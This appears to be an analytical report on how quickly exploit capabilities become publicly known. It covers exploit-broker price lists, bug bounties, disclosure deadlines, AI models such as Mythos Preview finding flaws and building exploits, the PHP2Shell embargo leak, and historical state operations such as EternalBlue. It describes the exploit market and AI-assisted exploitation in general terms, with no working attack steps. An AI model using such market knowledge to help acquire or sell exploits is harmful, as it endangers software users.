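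All these delays are measured from an attack, or from when somebody noticed it. The ability usually existed earlier, particularly when attackers use cheap downloadable models, which were four to seven months behind closed ones in AISI's tests. If an attacker adopts a downloadable model immediately and the public learns of the attack two to three months later, the report comes six to ten months after the best closed models had the same skill. The delay could be much longer for a careful agency with a private model. The SolarWinds intruders might have stayed hidden longer if they had not attacked a security company.

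## Do prices for secret exploits give early warning?

Public prices for secret exploits are too crude and change too slowly to give much warning. In principle, prices could reveal a change early, because an agency that hides its attacks may still buy some of its exploits. If AI made good exploits cheap, traders would probably notice before any victim did, and prices might fall before investigators caught an attack.

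### How the market works

Researchers who find a serious flaw can report it to the software's maker or sell it in secret. Buyers include exploit brokers, who turn the flaws into ready-to-use tools for governments, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. Some agencies buy directly. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) reports that a leaked budget allotted America's National Security Agency $25.1 million for secret purchases of software flaws in 2013. AI agents compiled much of it from court records, leaks and news reports, so its individual figures should be treated with some caution.

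The same flaw can have very different prices. According to the compilation, one US agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version. The agency paid $50,000 without that condition, and another agency had offered $10,000.

Buyers usually pay more for an exclusive sale, because each additional user raises the chance that someone will discover the exploit. Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company whose emails leaked in 2015, paid between $39,000 and $45,000 for each of three Flash exploits that the seller could also sell to others. It paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit.

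Hacking Team paid half the price of one of the Flash exploits at first and the rest in two later payments of a quarter each. Staged payment protects a buyer whose exploit soon stops working. Loeb (2016) found in accounts of the leaked emails that it also helps when the two sides don't trust each other. D'Antoine (2026) writes in *Introducing the Half-Day* that buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it.

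An ordinary software update can break an exploit without fixing the underlying flaw. Government buyers therefore often require the seller to keep the exploit working, according to the market analysis *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026). A high price may include months of this maintenance.

### What brokers advertise

News reports often treat four kinds of price as the same: brokers' advertised offers, prices paid, software makers' rewards for reporting flaws, and asking prices on criminal forums. For an attack on a current iPhone, the highest is about 400 times the lowest.

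The advertised offers have the longest history. Zerodium, an American broker, published its first price list in 2015. Crowdfense, in Dubai, and Operation Zero, in Russia, later advertised prices too. The table shows the most each broker offered for a remote attack on a phone or the Chrome browser. Most of the figures come from the compilation, but those for 2024 come from SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* and those for April 2026 come from TrendAI.

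| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android phone | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million | | |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million (desktop) |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million | $3 million |
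| August 2025 | Operation Zero | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | |
| April 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million | $3 million (phone), $1.5 million (desktop) |

The highest offer for an iPhone exploit, excluding Operation Zero's, rose 14-fold between 2015 and 2024. But that figure combines price lists from Zerodium and Crowdfense, which had different customers. Zerodium never offered more than $2.5 million, and it appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Crowdfense offered the same amount for a desktop Chrome exploit in 2026 as in 2019, while its iPhone offer more than doubled.

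Operation Zero's offers are the least believable. Until early 2023 it advertised up to $200,000. It later offered $20 million, a hundred times as much, but by August 2025 it had cut that offer by almost 90 percent. That was eight months before Mythos Preview, so advertised prices can fall sharply without AI that writes good exploits.

Crowdfense's budget limits how much we can infer from its price list. The whole 2024 program was worth $30 million, enough to buy four iPhone exploit chains at $7 million each with $2 million left over. Payouts started at $10,000, according to Security Affairs.

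### What buyers have paid

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the American defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US and its closest allies. He stole eight exploits and sold them to the broker Operation Zero for $1.3 million, or about $162,500 each. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero in February 2026, as SecurityWeek reported.

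The compilation compares that average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and treats the gap as the most important fact in exploit pricing. But the offer was for a complete chain of exploits for a phone, and the eight exploits may have been parts of chains or targeted other products. The seller was also a thief, and so in a poor position to bargain. The case proves that the broker could get state-quality exploits for far less than its advertised price, but it doesn't show what the broker would have paid an honest seller for a complete chain.

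Other known sales are just as hard to compare. In 2012 a US government contractor paid $250,000 for an iPhone exploit, of which the middleman kept 15 percent. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone it already had, which is a different task from breaking into a phone remotely. Hacking Team's leaked emails show that the company negotiated the price of one exclusive exploit down about 20 percent from the seller's first offer, and another down 37 percent.

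Confirmed sales are the best evidence of what exploits cost, but they are too few, and their terms differ too much, to reveal a trend.

### Bounties and dark-web prices

A software maker pays a *bug bounty* to someone who reports a flaw so it can be fixed. In October 2025 Apple raised its top bounty from $1 million to $2 million, for attacks comparable to those of commercial spyware companies. Bonuses could take the total above $5 million. The maximum for an attack that needs one click from the user rose from $250,000 to $1 million.

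Apple explained that new defenses, including Memory Integrity Enforcement, had made iPhone exploits much harder to develop, and that it wanted researchers to keep trying. The increase is therefore good evidence that these defenses had raised the cost of an exploit. It is a poor guide to the usual reward, since Apple had paid just over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of about $44,000 each.

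Bounties and contest prizes are usually lower than brokers' offers because flaws disclosed through them are soon fixed. TrendAI, whose Zero Day Initiative runs the Pwn2Own contest, found that the broker Crowdfense offered 20 to 40 times as much as Pwn2Own for a complete chain of phone exploits, but only two to five times as much for a home router exploit.

Dark-web asking prices are the least reliable. On April 27, 2026, a seller asked $17,000 for exclusive rights to a claimed iPhone exploit chain, or as little as $900 for a shared copy, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). The seller claimed it gave access to a current iPhone's messages, photos and passwords, and worked 95 percent of the time. About a week later, another seller asked $80,000 for an exploit against Joomla, a program for building websites, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day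 exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026).

The current-iPhone exploit listed for $17,000 probably didn't work as described. It was priced at about a fifth of the Joomla exploit, and a researcher with a working iPhone exploit could have approached a broker offering millions. The listing is therefore not evidence that AI has made phone exploits cheap.

### A simple model of the price

Ellis argues that a flaw has no fixed price, only a value to a particular buyer. That value is what the buyer expects to gain from access, minus the costs of finding the flaw, keeping the exploit working and risking exposure. Leaving out those costs gives a simple upper limit:

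most a buyer will pay = value of access per month × expected life in months

If access to a certain phone is worth $100,000 a month and the exploit has a 2 percent chance each month of ceasing to work, it should last 50 months on average, and the buyer could pay up to $5 million. If faster patching raises that chance to 10 percent, the expected life falls to 10 months and the limit to $1 million. RAND estimated in 2017 that a typical exploit lasts 6.9 years, which Ellis considers almost certainly too long for 2026.

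The actual price can be far below this limit if the buyer has a cheaper alternative. If AI lets another team build an equally good exploit for $200,000, nobody needs to pay $5 million. The alternative can also be a stolen password or a bribed employee.

Prices for network equipment exploits probably show this effect. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit against products from Cisco or Citrix, and Amazon's intruder used zero-days in both companies' products. Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit is 70 times as much, although a single Cisco or Citrix exploit can expose a whole organization to spying. TrendAI considers these exploits underpriced for the access they give. The most likely reason is that more people can write them.

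Stronger mitigations can raise the price instead. Fewer people can then build a working exploit, and the buyer has fewer other ways in, so each month of access may be worth more. Suppose that value doubles from $100,000 to $200,000 a month while faster patching halves the exploit's life from 50 months to 25. The most a buyer would pay is still $5 million, so someone watching only the price would miss both changes.

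Contract terms can also hide a change in how much a seller can expect to receive. Suppose a broker pays $5 million in ten equal monthly installments, starting on the day of sale, and stops paying if the exploit fails. The seller can expect about $4.6 million if the exploit has a 2 percent chance of failing each month, but only about $3.3 million if the chance is 10 percent, even though the advertised price is the same.

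D'Antoine, who runs the offensive-research company Margin Research, thinks AI is already shortening exploits' lives. She calls an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw but AI models search the software so heavily that someone else will probably find it soon. She expects sudden gluts and shortages instead of a steady fall in prices. She gives no prices to support this, and her company benefits if customers keep valuing human researchers, but her argument fits the many duplicate reports that Linux maintainers receive.

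### How to tell the causes apart

A price fall could mean that exploits die sooner or that AI has made them cheaper to produce. Other information about the market would help to distinguish these causes:

| What to watch | If exploits die sooner | If AI makes them cheaply | If mitigations get stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Number on offer | Changes little | Rises | Falls |
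| Contract terms | More staged payment, and promises to replace dead exploits | Less extra money for exclusivity, since others may find the same flaw | More money at once, even for partial chains |
| Which prices move | Those for products whose makers patch fastest | Those for products that AI attacks best | Those for products with the new defense |
| Sellers | Mostly the same | Many newcomers | Fewer, mostly established teams |

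Outsiders can seldom see contracts or count the exploits on offer. Prices by type of target are more useful because Crowdfense, an exploit buyer, publishes them. In 2026 AI models became good at gaining full rights on a computer from an ordinary account, but no public result showed one breaking into a current phone remotely. If AI were driving prices, Crowdfense's $100,000 offers for Windows or Linux exploits that gain full rights this way should fall well before its $7 million offer for an iPhone exploit.

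Small teams are already producing such exploits with AI. In May 2026, three people at the security company Calif used Mythos Preview to combine two flaws and gain full rights on a Mac protected by Memory Integrity Enforcement. The work took five days, according to *AI批量轰炸苹果bug赏金计划，审核团队已下线* (程, 2026). Bynario, an Italian start-up, used ChatGPT to find a similar Mac flaw. HotHardware's *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* gives its estimated black-market value as $100,000 to $200,000, but nobody paid that. If many teams can find such flaws, their price will fall.

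New sellers are a less certain sign, because they can also get their exploits from leaks. ForkLog describes Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits that an American defense contractor probably wrote. By March 2026, spies and then criminals had used it. Its spread added to the supply of phone exploits without the use of AI.

Politics can also move prices. Prize money at the Tianfu Cup, China's main hacking contest, fell about 93 percent, from $1.88 million in 2021 to about $140,000 in 2023, as the contest became more secretive. An observer who used the prizes to judge how hard exploits are to develop would have mistaken this drop for a sign that they had become much easier.

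### What has changed since April 2026

The available evidence since Mythos Preview consists of offers, bounties and asking prices, and includes no confirmed sale to a government or broker. It gives no reliable sign that state-grade exploits have become cheaper.

In May, ForkLog found Crowdfense still offering up to $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android. A month was too short for much to change, and Crowdfense seems slow to adjust its prices anyway. Apple doubled its bounty after introducing Memory Integrity Enforcement, but Crowdfense's top iPhone offer stayed at its 2024 level. The unchanged prices are therefore only weak evidence that AI can't write state-grade exploits, because they would probably be the same if it could.

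CNews' *Доля атак с эксплуатацией уязвимостей снова начала расти* (2026) reports that the Russian security company BI.ZONE also saw no sharp changes in dark-web prices by August. Zero-days for business equipment started at $50,000 and could exceed $100,000. Exploits made up 13 percent of forum advertisements, down from 18 percent in 2025. BI.ZONE attributed the smaller share to forum closures that pushed sellers into private channels. It said prices were steady because AI could not write a complete working exploit.

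That view of AI was already doubtful. Mythos Preview had written complete exploits in April, and Google believed that criminals had used AI to develop one by May. Perhaps most criminals could not yet get such results from the models available to them. The move to private channels also means the visible advertisements may no longer represent the market. Some sales close within six hours, according to Antipov (2026) in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, so even the advertisements that remain can disappear quickly.

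Bounties have changed more clearly. By early May, Google had cut its rewards for Chrome flaws and raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* explains that the Android program now favors flaws that are harder for AI to find. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sharply reduced its public bounties in July. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that in August Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once, because of a flood of poor AI-written ones, but kept its top rewards.

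Google's reward changes most closely match what we would expect if AI made bugs easier to find, since rewards fell in one area and rose in another that is harder for AI. But Google was already finding many Chrome bugs with its own models, so it had less reason to pay outsiders for them. The cut is good evidence that AI has made browser bugs easier to find, but weak evidence about complete browser exploits.

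The cost of finding flaws has fallen even faster. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven publicly available models on one serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. No model could find it in May, but one found it for $43 in July, and by September the cost was $4.24. Xint, which sells AI bug finding, chose a flaw it knew was there, so a real search would cost more. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026) reports that researchers found over 300 flaws in WordPress add-ons for about $20 each, plus 30 to 60 minutes of their time to check each one. The researchers warned that finding flaws in better-written software might cost far more.

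A $4 bug is consistent with a $1.5 million offer for a desktop Chrome exploit, because the broker wants a complete, reliable exploit chain that nobody else knows about, and the bug may be the cheapest part of it.

### Why price signals arrive late

Crowdfense advertised prices for phone exploits in 2019, raised them in 2024, and had not changed its top iPhone and Android offers by May 2026. If it waits as long before the next change, the public could learn of a fall in prices years after sellers do. There are also fewer price lists to compare, because Zerodium has apparently closed and Operation Zero is under sanctions.

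Prices actually paid can take just as long to become public. The FBI paid for its iPhone exploit in March 2016, and the public learned the price in April 2021. Williams signed a contract with Operation Zero in December 2023, a little over two years before the US sanctions. Google changed its bounties less than four weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. So bounties are the fastest of these signals, but they are also the furthest from what a state would pay.

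Brokers also benefit from advertising high prices, which attract researchers and free publicity and make government customers think exploits are scarce. A broker that could get good exploits cheaply with AI would have little reason to announce it. It could leave the $7 million offer on its website, buy fewer exploits at that price, and keep charging its customers as before.

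## How long do disclosure rules and publication choices hide results?

Brokers keep exploits secret so they can sell them. Researchers who want a flaw fixed also keep it secret for a while, so that attackers don't learn of it before users have a patch. When an AI system finds a flaw in important software, the public typically waits one to four months for the details. Developers announce their models' abilities before then, so outsiders can't check the claims at first.

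### From a private report to public details

Suppose a researcher finds the overflow in the law firm's picture program. Under coordinated disclosure, she sends the program's maker a private report with a picture that triggers the flaw. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw, writes a patch and releases it in an update. The law firm and other users can install the update. Some do so within hours, and others never do. The researcher then publishes the technical details. Security people call the period of secrecy before publication an *embargo*.

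Most researchers set a deadline so that the maker can't delay forever. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021, a maker had 90 days to release a patch. If it did, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it, so a patch on day 83 meant publication on day 113. If there was no patch by day 90, the team usually published anyway. For flaws that attackers were already using, the maker had seven days to release a patch.

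A patch can also take a long time to reach users because it passes through several companies. A chip maker may fix its code months before a phone maker includes the fix in an update. To put pressure on the companies in between, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces, within about a week, that it has reported a flaw. These notices name the maker, the product and the deadline but give no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, one notice lists a report to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027 (Google Project Zero, 2026). The trial also includes a separate list for Google's AI agent Big Sleep, so outsiders can count its reports early, though they can't yet judge them.

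Project Zero ended the 90+30 rule on November 13, 2026. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now assumes attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately, so withholding details for another month gives users a false sense of safety.

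### Anthropic's and OpenAI's deadlines

Three days later, Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives makers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days to fix others, starting with reports sent on January 1, 2027. A maker that is close to a fix can get 14 more days. Anthropic will usually publish full details 30 days after a patch. A serious flaw patched on day 30 would become fully public around day 60, compared with up to 135 days under the old rules.

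Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline, because a flaw's severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix the flaws that would do the most harm.

OpenAI's June 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software set no default deadline for making them public. This helps developers whose fixes are difficult, but outsiders can't tell when a result is overdue.

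Anthropic's deadlines also have exceptions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company was giving maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that had already passed the 90-day limit. The new policy also doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from the free scanning service that sent curl 45 reports.

### Mythos Preview: claims in April, evidence later

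When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were unpatched, according to a daily.dev summary of the company's post. Outsiders could examine a few examples but had to take the claim of thousands of serious flaws largely on trust. The same problem arose in February, when Anthropic said that an earlier model had found over 500 flaws. Malcolm (2026) pointed out in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* that the company had listed only three.

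The lack of patches in April was weak evidence against Anthropic's claims, because a developer would have had few repaired flaws to show so early whether it was telling the truth or exaggerating.

Better evidence came on May 22, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on a review of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed that 1,094 of them (62 percent) were high or critical. Anthropic hired the firms, so they weren't fully independent, but the April claim held up fairly well.

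Maintainers repaired the flaws much more slowly:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and the average presumably leaves out the unpatched ones. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

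In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that the public had to trust a company that withheld the details. The 90-day deadline explained much of this in June, but it explains less of November's 12 percent. Maintainers may be overloaded, or they may think many of the flaws can wait, as curl's maintainers did. Anthropic probably also misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

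Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing have reported far more flaws, mostly in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. A survey of partners counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Outsiders can check very little of that total. VulnCheck searched public vulnerability records early on and found only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

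### What a published hash proves

The digital fingerprints Anthropic released for its secret reports are hashes. A *hash function* turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one letter of the document gives a completely different string. Nobody can work backward from the string to the document, or in practice write a second document with the same string.

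The researcher who found the law firm's flaw could publish a hash of her report in April and the report itself in July. Anyone could then hash the report, and if the two hashes matched, she must have had exactly that report in April. The report needs enough unpredictable detail that nobody can discover its contents early by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each published hash covers the affected program, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and the demonstration file. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the public sees only the hash and a date. Anthropic reveals the program's name when the embargo ends.

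A matching hash gives no information about failed attempts or human help. It also doesn't prove that the flaw is real or that nobody else found it first. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider therefore needs a copy of the list saved at the time to prove when Anthropic had a report.

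A finder could also publish thousands of hashes and later reveal only the reports that turned out well. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash and by marking entries it has withdrawn. Readers can count the withdrawn entries, but they can't see the contents of any that Anthropic withdrew before revealing them.

### The PHP embargo leaks

PHP runs on about 70 percent of websites whose server language is known. In August 2026, researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, found two flaws in PHP that let a stranger take over a web server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits GPT-5.6 Sol with the discovery and reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but had not thought it urgent.

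The exploit was the more important result. In Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz's researchers describe the steps it needed as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and say that AI made them much easier. The case is good evidence that AI can help experts turn a neglected flaw into a powerful attack. The public did not learn of it until October 21.

Some outsiders knew about the flaws earlier. Amazon's decoys recorded the early attempt on October 17, four days before the planned release. Three days later, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' catalog numbers and wrote that the flaws allowed a complete takeover. By about 2 a.m. GMT on October 21, 12 hours before the patches came out, several attackers were trying exploits on the decoys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.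 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it.

Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. The timing is slight evidence of a leak, because Linux distributors had received the patches early and more people knew about them as the release approached. But another team with a similar model could have found the flaws independently.

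The first confirmed successful attack came after the patches, according to Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*. The embargo therefore probably protected most users, although a careful attacker could have succeeded earlier unnoticed.

### Who gains from publishing, and who from silence

AI developers have good reasons to announce results early, because a striking discovery attracts customers and gives a company influence over policy. The Bank of England's governor asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, and the company was preparing to do so within weeks of announcing Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

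Independent researchers want credit and bounties, which usually go to whoever reports a flaw first. Google's *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, so a researcher who waits is more likely to lose both. Google will also automatically publish most reports submitted on or after December 1, 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

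Brokers and spy agencies prefer silence because an exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker can repair the flaw. A company that admits to an unpatched flaw may attract attackers and lawsuits.

A developer may withhold a model as well as the flaws the model finds. Anthropic had a sound reason to restrict Mythos Preview because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, the model is skilled at writing exploits. But the restriction also kept most outsiders from repeating the company's tests. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic relaxed this rule in mid-May, according to Quartz.

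Governments can also require companies to report flaws to them privately. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The rules also restrict what researchers may publish before a patch exists and what they may share with foreign organizations. If a researcher reports a flaw to a Chinese maker under a 90-day deadline, the ministry could know of it 88 days before the public. This gives Chinese agencies an opportunity to use the flaws in attacks, though it doesn't prove that they do.

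### Typical delays

The delays below start from the earliest known date, which is often only a month.

| Result | Start | Public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug: Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw | Reported in early October 2024 | About a month later | About 1 month |
| Bug: Project Zero's report to Apple | October 30, 2026 | January 28, 2027, at the latest | Up to 90 days |
| Exploit: PHP | August 2026 | October 21, 2026 | 7 to 12 weeks |
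| Withheld model: announcement of Mythos Preview | Anthropic began using it in February 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Withheld model: vetted security workers can apply to use Mythos models | February 2026 | October 6, 2026 | 7 to 8 months |

The full account of an exploit can come out after the patch. On May 22 Anthropic was still preparing its analysis of an exploit that let an attacker forge a bank's website certificate, although the makers of the encryption library wolfSSL had already fixed the flaw. Anthropic's rules at the time allowed about 45 days between a patch and the details. A bug therefore probably stays hidden for one to three months, and an exploit write-up for two to four. The public may learn of a withheld model within two months, but most outsiders may wait more than half a year for access to it or its successors.

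### Is AI ending embargoes or lengthening them?

An embargo works only while nobody else finds the flaw. If *n* groups search the same software and each has a chance *p* of finding the flaw in a month, then

chance that nobody finds it in *t* months = (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If 10 groups each have a 1 percent chance per month of finding the flaw, it has a 74 percent chance of staying secret for three months. With 100 groups, the chance is 5 percent for three months and 37 percent for one month. These figures are invented, and the groups aren't fully independent if they use the same models. Still, the example shows why a 90-day embargo makes less sense when many people have good bug-finding tools.

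Anthropic and Project Zero cited this risk as a reason for their shorter deadlines. Critics doubt makers can keep up. The researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws and could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones.

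The number of flaws is also lengthening the wait in practice. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 532, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458:

4,458 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1,390 days

This shows how far repairs have fallen behind discovery. It is not a forecast, because maintainers will never fix some of these flaws and may work faster with AI.

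Shorter deadlines don't help with flaws that nobody has reported, because the deadline starts when a flaw is reported, not when it is discovered. By November 2, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but the company had passed only 1,862 of those to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. VulnCheck found 18 cases in which maintainers had already patched a flaw by the time Anthropic reported it.

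Individual discoveries should therefore become public sooner after a report, while totals of patched flaws fall further behind what AI can do. The number of candidate flaws is more current but includes false alarms. The share of a random sample of candidates that outside reviewers confirm would be a better early measure than either count, provided the developer doesn't choose the sample.

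## How far ahead of public knowledge have states been?

A researcher who follows disclosure rules keeps a flaw secret for months, but intelligence agencies can keep secrets much longer. In one case, a state knew a code-breaking method 16 years before the public discovered it. Most of states' known leads over the public are shorter, and several were not leads in knowledge.

An agency can be ahead in three ways. It may know an *idea* that no outsider has published, such as a new way to break ciphers. It may hold an *exploit* for a particular flaw, even if outsiders understand that type of flaw well. Or it may run an *operation* that nobody detects, perhaps using well-known methods. An agency that used an ordinary overflow to read the law firm's mail undetected for two years would have a two-year lead in operations but none in ideas.

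### Nine gaps with known dates

The secret dates below are mostly the latest possible ones, so the true gaps may be longer.

| Case | Secret by | Public | Gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, the concept | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Idea |
| Public-key cryptography, a practical method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | Idea |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Idea |
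| Equation Group | 2001 | February 2015 | About 14 years | Operations (a group's whole activity) |
| Stuxnet | November 2007 | June 2010 | 2 years 7 months | Operation |
| Windows shortcut flaw, later used by Stuxnet | 2008 | Mid-2010 | About 2 years | Exploit |
| Flame's forged certificate | February 2010 | June 2012 | 2 years 4 months | Exploit (a new variant of a public idea) |
| EternalBlue | About 2012 | March 2017 | About 5 years | Exploit |
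| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | About 4 years | Operation |

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography four to six years before public researchers did. The technique lets strangers exchange secret messages, because each person can publish the key that locks a message and keep private the key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ worked out in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the concept in 1976, and three researchers at MIT rediscovered Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, more than 20 years after Cocks's discovery.

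Differential cryptanalysis recovers a cipher's key by analysing how small differences between messages change the encrypted results. IBM's engineers knew the technique by 1974, while they were designing the cipher that became the US government's standard. They strengthened the cipher against the technique and, after talks with America's National Security Agency (NSA), kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and one of the IBM designers disclosed the company's earlier work in 1994. The longest gap in the table for an idea therefore involved a private company as well as a state.

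Flame, a spying program found in the Middle East in 2012, passed itself off as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft certificate. The forgers had made two certificates with the same hash under MD5, an old hash function that no longer prevents this. Academics had published that type of attack in 2007 and forged a certificate themselves in 2008. The general idea was therefore public first, although Flame is often cited as proof of secret mathematics. Flame's variant of the attack was new to the academics and clearly the work of experts.

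Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Somebody submitted an early version to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognized it for more than two and a half years. One of the four Windows zero-days in the later version had appeared in a security magazine in 2009, but Microsoft had not fixed it. The Equation Group, which researchers widely link to the NSA, had been using another, in the way Windows displays shortcuts, since 2008. The security company Kaspersky described that group in 2015 and traced it back at least 14 years, to 2001, though individual break-ins may have been much shorter.

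EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for Windows file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. No victim publicly identified it during that time. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

Operation Triangulation broke into iPhones through messages the owner did not have to open. Notebookcheck reports that the attackers had been compromising devices since 2019. Kaspersky found the spyware on its own staff's phones and reported it in June 2023. Dark Reading's *'Operation Triangulation' Spyware Attackers Bypass iPhone Memory Protections* reports that the attack used four zero-days and that Kaspersky's researchers called it the most sophisticated attack chain they had seen. The attack also exploited an undocumented hardware feature. The Stack notes that Russian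 agencies blamed the NSA, but nobody has published proof.

The Triangulation chain worked on iOS versions up to 16.2, which came out in December 2022, so the attackers must have tested or updated it long after 2019. Four years is a fair minimum for how long the operation ran, but the age of each exploit is unknown.

All the cases in the table where states clearly had ideas before the public did began in the 1970s, when few people outside governments studied ciphers. The later cases mostly show that states could keep an exploit or an operation secret. That requires skill, but not knowledge beyond what the best outside researchers could have worked out.

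### RAND's 207 secret exploits

The best public evidence of how long a typical exploit stays secret is the dataset in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017). It covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all from a group of exploit developers given the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for states, and states used many of its products. Another 20 to 30 exploits were left out because they were too sensitive to share.

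Three analysts took dates from BUSBY's code and notes. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching for signs that an outsider had published it. They counted an exploit as dead even if someone had only mentioned the flaw on a mailing list as an ordinary bug.

Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY discovered the flaw (uncertainty range for the average: 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile.

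Once a developer had a suitable flaw, writing the exploit took a median of 22 days. Almost a third of exploits took a week or less, and the slowest took 955 days. These figures suggest that fast development explains little of an exploit gap of several years. BUSBY usually kept an exploit for years because nobody else found and published the flaw.

AI could shorten both periods. GPT-6 Astra needed about 41 hours to find flaws in a browser and finish an exploit chain for the public version. That comparison favors Astra somewhat, because BUSBY's clock ran until an exploit was reliable enough for a client. Faster rediscovery would matter more to an agency with a large stockpile. At 5.7 percent a year, about 84 of 100 exploits would survive three years:

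100 × 0.943³ ≈ 84

If AI raised the yearly rate to 30 percent, an invented figure, only 34 would survive.

The study has serious limits. All the data came from one supplier, and only 127 exploits had dates complete enough for the lifetime estimate. Ablon and Bogart compared BUSBY's flaws with public knowledge, so they couldn't measure how often two rival agencies hold the same flaw, and a flaw they counted as secret might have been known to several governments. The 20 to 30 exploits missing from the data may have been among the most valuable.

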